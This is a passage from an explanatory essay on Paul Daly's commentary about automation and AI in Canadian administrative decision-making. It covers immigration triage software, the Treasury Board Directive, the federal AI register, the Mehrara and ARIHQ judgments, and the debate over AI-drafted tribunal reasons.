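- assessing performance, for example by estimating how tired aviation workers will be on a given schedule
- directing enforcement, for example by looking for patterns of fraud in immigration applications
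- advising people on what they might be eligible for, as with Quaid, an immigration chatbot that had given more than 70,000 automated replies
- sorting applications, as when the Express Entry programme ranks would-be immigrants and invites the top candidates to apply for permanent residence
- making eligibility decisions or helping officials to make them, most notably on visas

Daly concluded that technology was "rarely, if ever" displacing human decisions, and that both the hopes and the fears about it went beyond the facts. Most of the systems were used long before anyone decided a claim. He still thought they could do harm. If facial recognition directs investigators towards one group, for instance, members of that group are burdened even when the investigators find nothing. His conclusion depends on what departments chose to publish, and he noted that less information was available on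 some immigration tools, including one called Chinook.

### Visas and marriages

The most sophisticated systems Daly found were at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada. Applicants for a temporary resident visa must be eligible, which depends partly on whether they are likely to leave Canada on time. They must also be admissible, which depends on matters such as their criminal record. The department automated part of the eligibility decision.

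The software first removed applications with certain signs of complexity, such as a traveller accompanied by a child. It sorted the rest into low-, medium- and high-complexity groups. It automatically approved the eligibility of applicants in the low group, and officers decided eligibility for the other two. The software could not refuse anyone, and an officer still checked admissibility and made the final decision on every file. During the pilot, officers received a random sample of about 10% of the automatic approvals without knowing how the software had classified them.

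The department built a similar system for Canadians who sponsor a spouse or common-law partner for permanent residence. The model, based on past approvals, found some couples eligible with no human involved, but only an officer could refuse them. In the same study, Daly remarked that Canada was "a long way" from machine learning tools deciding whether marriages are genuine. This was true of refusals but is hard to reconcile with the automated findings of eligibility.

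Daly's main concern was bias towards conventional marriages. A couple who get engaged, hold a wedding, move in together and have children seem like an easy case only because they fit social norms about marriage. A model based on past approvals is likely to favour such couples. Daly acknowledged that officers have the same bias, and asked whether faster approvals were worth the harm of entrenching it.

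Automating only approvals can also make officers more suspicious of all the remaining couples, because software handles the easy files and officers see only the harder ones. Daly recommended mixing in random files that the software had already approved, without telling the officers which ones they were. He later reported that the department had adopted similar safeguards, including ongoing checks on whether officers would approve the same people as the software. Those checks could catch couples whom the model should not have approved, but they would not necessarily reveal that it was leaving unconventional couples for slower review by officers.

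The department also kept the model's rules from its officers to prevent automation bias. This is in some tension with Daly's earlier argument about fettering, that an official must understand the technology to consider an exception. The problem is smaller here because the officer decides the remaining cases without the model's analysis. But a wife who wants to know why her husband's file did not go through automatically would have to ask someone other than the officer.

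### The Directive and its impact assessments

Departments publish impact assessments because of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the public service, introduced the directive in 2019. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. Before using such a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire about its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (May 2023), Daly counted 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation.

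The answers place the system at one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows software to decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels but requires a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels. A department also needs the Treasury Board's approval to run a system at the highest level. The Directive deals with part of the opacity problem by requiring departments to keep the right to test proprietary software.

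Daly called the Directive helpful but found several gaps. It required individual explanations only for negative decisions, so a biased approval could go unnoticed. It did not address automation bias. Its impact levels depend partly on whether a decision's effects are reversible, so a scheme like Robo-debt might not have counted as high-impact, even though Daly thought such decisions could call for human judgment. The immigration department had similarly emphasised that refused visitors could apply again.

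He also wrote that the Directive was not binding, carried no sanctions and did not apply to internal services. The last point was already out of date, because the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had extended it to internal services in April 2023. The point about sanctions needs qualification, because slides on the North American Plant Protection Organization's website describe the Directive as mandatory, and the Directive allows the Treasury Board to impose consequences on departments that do not comply. But the Treasury Board both writes the rules and decides what to do when a department breaks them, which supports Daly's case for a specialised watchdog. He went on to discuss such a watchdog in the paper that the post summarises.

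The government updated the Directive again in June 2025, according to the NAPPO slides. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by the technology vendor Button, gives June 24, 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

### The federal register

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, which covered more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues examined all 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that 39% were in production and 44% were still in development.

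These figures fit Daly's impression that most government AI does not decide anyone's claim. But he had left internal systems off his map, so comparing it with these figures cannot show whether automated decisions have become more common. Some of the registered systems come close to individual decisions. The border agency scores courier packages for risk, and the employment department uses software to find Employment Insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. The department also has a tool that highlights details for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers.

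Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers only systems that play a part in administrative decisions, so a system on the register may not have been through an impact assessment.

Das and colleagues also found that the entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or how much discretion they keep, and many do not mention the possibility of error. Daly had described one tool, which reads employers' comments on records of employment, as a limited pilot for simple decisions. The register now describes it in language that suggests stable performance. The researchers conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries, not the systems in use, so officials may have more training and discretion than the register shows, but the woman with the $800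 debt would need that information to ask for an exception.

The division between routine and difficult immigration cases has lasted. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister responsible, reports that the immigration department uses AI to speed up routine, low-risk applications for temporary work permits, passports and temporary residence.

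The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted the public about the register from January to March 2026. In June it reported in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* that a draft of the second version was on schedule for the end of the year. The government has committed to a register that covers how developers trained each model and what departments do to find and reduce bias.

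## What does he say about AI in tribunals and in judicial review?

The systems Daly surveyed in 2023 mostly sorted files and predicted risks. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can also write the reasons for a decision. Judges have focused on those reasons in judicial review since *Vavilov*. In 2019 Daly worried that opaque software would leave people without an explanation. He now thinks software could help officials explain their decisions better, as long as a human still makes them.

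### Five uses for a tribunal

Daly sets out this more hopeful view in "Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Tribunals", which he posted in December 2024. Ng and Groves (2025), two Australian legal scholars, included it in their collection *Automation in Governance*, where the bookseller Books Express lists it as chapter 13. In *New Paper*, a post on Administrative Law Matters, Daly calls the paper "fairly optimistic".

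Daly has reservations about AI in the daily work of government but thinks tribunals may be an unusually good place to experiment. He argues that the purpose of tribunals since the nineteenth century has been to make decisions more efficiently and effectively, and he sees the same potential in AI. He still wants tribunals to analyse each use in context before adopting it.

But people want more than efficiency from a tribunal. A woman appealing her husband's visa refusal also wants an independent person to listen to her.

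He lists five uses "in increasing order of audacity". The mildest is communicating with the public and making websites easier to use. The wife could ask a chatbot which form she needs and when it is due, and check the answer against the tribunal's rules.

A tribunal could also use AI to assign cases to its members. In a case about a marriage, software might pick a member who knows the country where the couple married. But parties would want to know how the software assigns cases, because grant rates have varied widely between members of the Immigration and Refugee Board.

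AI could also sort incoming files so that members reach decisions as quickly as possible. A working group of the UK's Administrative Justice Council supports something similar, according to the Law Gazette. The group concluded that software could check whether a case meets the eligibility criteria, flag missing evidence and suggest a type of hearing.

The two boldest uses are drafting decisions and, "conceivably", making them. Daly sees a great difference between improving a website and "making life-defining decisions about individual rights and obligations", but concludes that tribunals could use AI in many ways. Drafting is the hardest use to place on his scale because it looks like clerical help, yet a person who signs a document that software wrote may have decided very little.

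### Better reasons and the lazy decision-maker

In another post on Administrative Law Matters, *You Couldn't Make it Up* (May 2026), Daly described himself as "increasingly bullish" about AI in public administration. He repeated the tribunals paper's suggestion that generative AI could help decision-makers give reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than they could give alone.

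Suppose a tribunal member has heard the wife's appeal and decided that the marriage is not genuine, because the couple gave conflicting accounts of their wedding. The member's draft decision explains the conflict but does not mention the joint lease that the wife submitted. A program that compared the draft with the file could flag the omission. The member would then have to explain why the lease did not persuade her, or reconsider.

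Daly also warned in the tribunals paper that "a lazy decision-maker will use generative AI to actually make decisions". Pressure of work could lead a diligent one to do the same. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google service analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit cases. The software would recommend a ruling, and a human referee would sign or revise it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

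A referee could hardly check a contested hearing in that time. In the visa example, the tribunal member made up her mind before she turned to the software, whereas the Nevada referee would begin with the software's answer. If the referee wrongly approved that answer, the claimant might have no remedy in court. Experts warned that a Nevada judge cannot replace the referee's view with their own.

### Chinook and the limits of disclosure

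People who suspect that software influenced a decision may struggle to find out whether it did. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian citizen, applied for a permit to study management at Royal Roads University in British Columbia, and her son applied for a visa to go with her. An officer refused both applications because she doubted that the two would leave Canada afterwards. The officer wrote in her notes that she had processed the file with software called Chinook.

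Chinook is an Excel-based tool that the immigration department developed in 2018 to cope with a growing number of applications. It arranges information from the department's main case system in columns and gives officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. Daly thinks it probably should not count as artificial intelligence.

In *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the applicants argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and that the government had not given the court a complete record. They also wanted the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that the officer had considered all the evidence. Justice Battista of the Federal Court rejected all three arguments.

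He called the fettering argument speculative. It relied partly on the applicants' own estimate of how little time the officer had, which the government disputed. He then considered three kinds of material that the applicants said were missing:

- Working notes are an officer's reminders to herself, much like sticky notes. Battista held that a court reviews the reasons an officer gives, and that judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to examine every earlier thought.
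- Risk indicators warn officers about patterns in past applications. A separate tool searches old files for features associated with problems such as fraud. Battista accepted that this raised legitimate concerns about bias, but there was no indicator on the Mehrara file.
- The spreadsheet only brought together the notes, any risk indicators and information that was already in the main case system.

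Mehrara still won, because the officer had not dealt with her detailed explanation of how the degree would help her run a production workshop. The officer also had not explained why she would have less reason to go home if she travelled with her son while her husband stayed in Iran. Battista set aside both refusals and sent the applications to a different officer.

In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on Administrative Law Matters, Daly interprets the court's judgment to mean that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the use of AI, and that officials need not disclose more unless their reasons suggest that automation made the decision unreasonable or unfair. He links this to deliberative secrecy, the rule that courts do not look into a decision-maker's internal deliberations without some reason to suspect unlawfulness. He concludes that sceptics should focus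 on access-to-information requests and new statutes instead of litigation.

That reading is somewhat stricter than the judgment. Battista relied on relevance, not deliberative secrecy. He found that the missing material had nothing to do with the error Mehrara alleged. He added that the answer might be different in other cases, particularly where a file contained risk indicators. Someone who could show from the start that an indicator had distorted a decision might therefore have more success than Mehrara.

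Daly's alternatives would help with part of the problem. An access request might produce a user manual or a policy on risk indicators, but it could not recover deleted records, and the department deleted Chinook's output every day. Mehrara's lawyers had not applied for an order to produce the material because they thought nothing was left. Battista warned that daily deletion might not be best practice, and that the duty to justify public power would be "hollow" without a basic understanding of how officials exercise it. A statute could require departments to keep the records.

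The judgment also raises a difficulty for Daly's hopes about better reasons. Battista held that a court can tell whether an official considered a piece of evidence by looking for an analysis of it in the reasons. This test is sensible when the official wrote the reasons, but generative AI could produce a plausible paragraph about every document on the file for an official who had read none of them. The court would then learn very little from the test.

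### An award that cited invented cases

In April 2026, a Quebec judge considered reasons that appeared to come from generative AI. Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults under contract with a public health authority, claimed about $1.2 million for a period before its first resident moved in. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. Osman's industry association, ARIHQ, gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

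The arbitrator had to explain why the contract could impose such a short deadline. He cited an article and four decisions, none of which existed. The reference numbers he gave for three of the decisions belonged to unrelated cases.

Quebec judges cannot annul an arbitrator's award just because its reasoning is wrong or unreasonable, but they can if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. The only sources the arbitrator had used to support his own legal analysis were invented. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result. Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

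Daly treats this as "a basic sub-delegation issue". Sub-delegation occurs when someone appointed by statute or agreement to make a decision passes the job to somebody else. Arbitrators and tribunal members may take help from clerks and colleagues, but must make the decision themselves. Daly acknowledges that this was a private arbitration, but calls it a cautionary tale for anyone who adjudicates.

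Daly's reading matches the judgment, but the evidence that the arbitrator delegated the decision to software was indirect. The invented citations show that he did not check his sources, but he might have decided for himself that the claim was late and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. Sheehan answered that proper checking might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

The authority defended the award by citing Federal Court cases in which applicants had complained about Chinook and lost. Sheehan replied that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

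The fate of a tribunal decision with the same flaw is less clear. Sheehan left open whether a court hearing an appeal or a judicial review could uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite such a breach. But a judge applying the reasonableness standard can examine the reasons directly, and would have trouble accepting reasons that depend on imaginary cases. The judge might then not need to decide whether there had been any delegation.

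### Asking for the prompts

Daly also finds in *ARIHQ* a "roadmap" for later cases. If a decision contains invented sources or other signs of generative AI, he thinks a court may be justified in looking behind deliberative secrecy. It could require the decision-maker to explain how they used the software and to hand over the prompts they typed into it. The prompts might help show whether a tribunal member had made any findings, since one who typed "put these findings into plain language" presumably had, while one who typed "who should win?" may not have.

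This goes well beyond what Sheehan did. He relied on the award and on proof that the citations were false, and he did not discuss prompts. He also drew a different lesson from deliberative secrecy. Arbitrators must not discuss a case with outsiders while deciding it, and Sheehan took this as a reason they must write their own decisions. He noted that giving confidential material to an AI tool could itself breach the duty of secrecy.

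Daly's proposal is nonetheless consistent with his reading of *Mehrara*. The reference to Chinook in the officer's notes gave no sign that the tool had caused an error, whereas an invented case is good reason to ask questions. But the proposal mostly catches careless people. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect reliance on AI when there are no obvious faults such as invented sources. A tribunal member who let software choose the winner and then checked every citation might never arouse suspicion.

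Tribunals therefore have to do much of the work of controlling AI use themselves. Daly suggests they could ban generative AI and enforce the ban by having members write decisions on computers that cannot access it. Or they could provide an internal system that marks the text it generates, for instance with a watermark. A ban would be hard to enforce against a member with a phone, and a watermark can identify generated text but can't show whether the member or the AI decided the case.

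He also points to a risk that neither measure removes. The Supreme Court of Canada has accepted that decision-makers may copy parts of the parties' submissions into their reasons. If a lawyer's submission cites an invented case, the error can end up in the decision even if the member never used AI. Daly wants tribunals to consider how to prevent this too.

### The case against AI-written reasons

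Sara Blake, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law in Canada*, gives tribunals simpler advice in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (2026). She points out that decision-makers already may not delegate the writing of reasons to a party, a lawyer or tribunal staff, and she reads *ARIHQ* as adding AI to that list. Marco Falco, a Toronto litigator, similarly argues that reasons, as well as decisions, "demand human discretion".

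Sheehan's judgment gives them some support, since he wrote that the chosen arbitrator should write the decision without delegating the task. But he also allowed help from clerks and researchers, and said that using AI as a drafting tool would not always invalidate an award. Blake acknowledges that Sheehan allowed for insignificant uses. Her title is better understood as cautious advice to tribunals than as a summary of what the court decided.

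Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal has adopted a rule close to Blake's advice. Kyrou (2026), the tribunal's president, described it to a judicial seminar in Edmonton. Under its code of conduct, non-judicial members must not use generative AI for guidance on the outcome of a case, to write any part of their reasons, or to get feedback on reasons they have already written. They may use it for general research if they enter no tribunal information and verify the results.

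Daly says at the end of his post on *ARIHQ* that he asked Claude to comment on his draft. An Australian tribunal member who asked Claude to comment on her reasons would break the code.

Daly and these critics agree that a lazy member must not let a chatbot decide a case. The Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal likewise promises in a practice note that its members will not use AI to make decisions. Daly and the critics disagree about whether writing the reasons is part of deciding. Daly thinks a member can make a decision and then use software to explain it better. Blake and the Australian code treat the reasons as work the member must do personally.

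Sheehan quoted a passage from the Quebec Court of Appeal that supports a good argument by the critics. People who decide cases often find that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it, and software that can justify almost any conclusion may keep them from finding this out. This should trouble Daly in particular, because he has long argued that officials must reason their way to a decision. A tribunal member who has software supply better reasons the day before the decision comes out has not necessarily thought any harder than one whose lawyers try to supply better reasons later in court.

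Perry (2025), an Australian judge, objects for a related reason. In *Lessons from Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, she argues that a duty to give reasons requires decision-makers to give their own, "warts and all", because courts check those reasons for mistakes. If software wrote any part of them, she thinks the search for error would become artificial, even if the tribunal member testified to having adopted the text. The member might also have breached the duty to give reasons.

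Pasquale rejects the comparison between AI and a law clerk. He argues that software only predicts words and has no experience to help it understand what a refusal means to someone. That argument may weaken as the technology improves, but his legal argument, which draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, does not depend on AI's limits. In that case, an Australian minister relied on a summary of what First Nations women had written about a sacred site threatened by a proposed development. The court held that the statute required him to consider their writing personally, so even a perfect summary would not have been enough.

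Pasquale does accept automation for simple, low-stakes matters such as a fishing licence, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an article on administrative decisions, is closer to Daly's position. It sets out circumstances in which AI-generated reasons can satisfy the duty to give reasons, and stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively.

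The quality of the decisions people receive now also matters. The officer who refused Mehrara overlooked a detailed study plan without using generative AI. A tool that prompted her to consider the plan before she sent the refusal might have spared Mehrara a court case. For that reason, the Australian ban on feedback seems harder to defend than the ban on drafting. A member who asks for comments on finished reasons has already done the thinking that the critics want to protect. Confidentiality is still a problem, though a secure internal system could reduce it. Kyrou's other concern is that a change meant to make a sentence clearer can alter its legal meaning, so the member would have to check every suggestion before accepting it.
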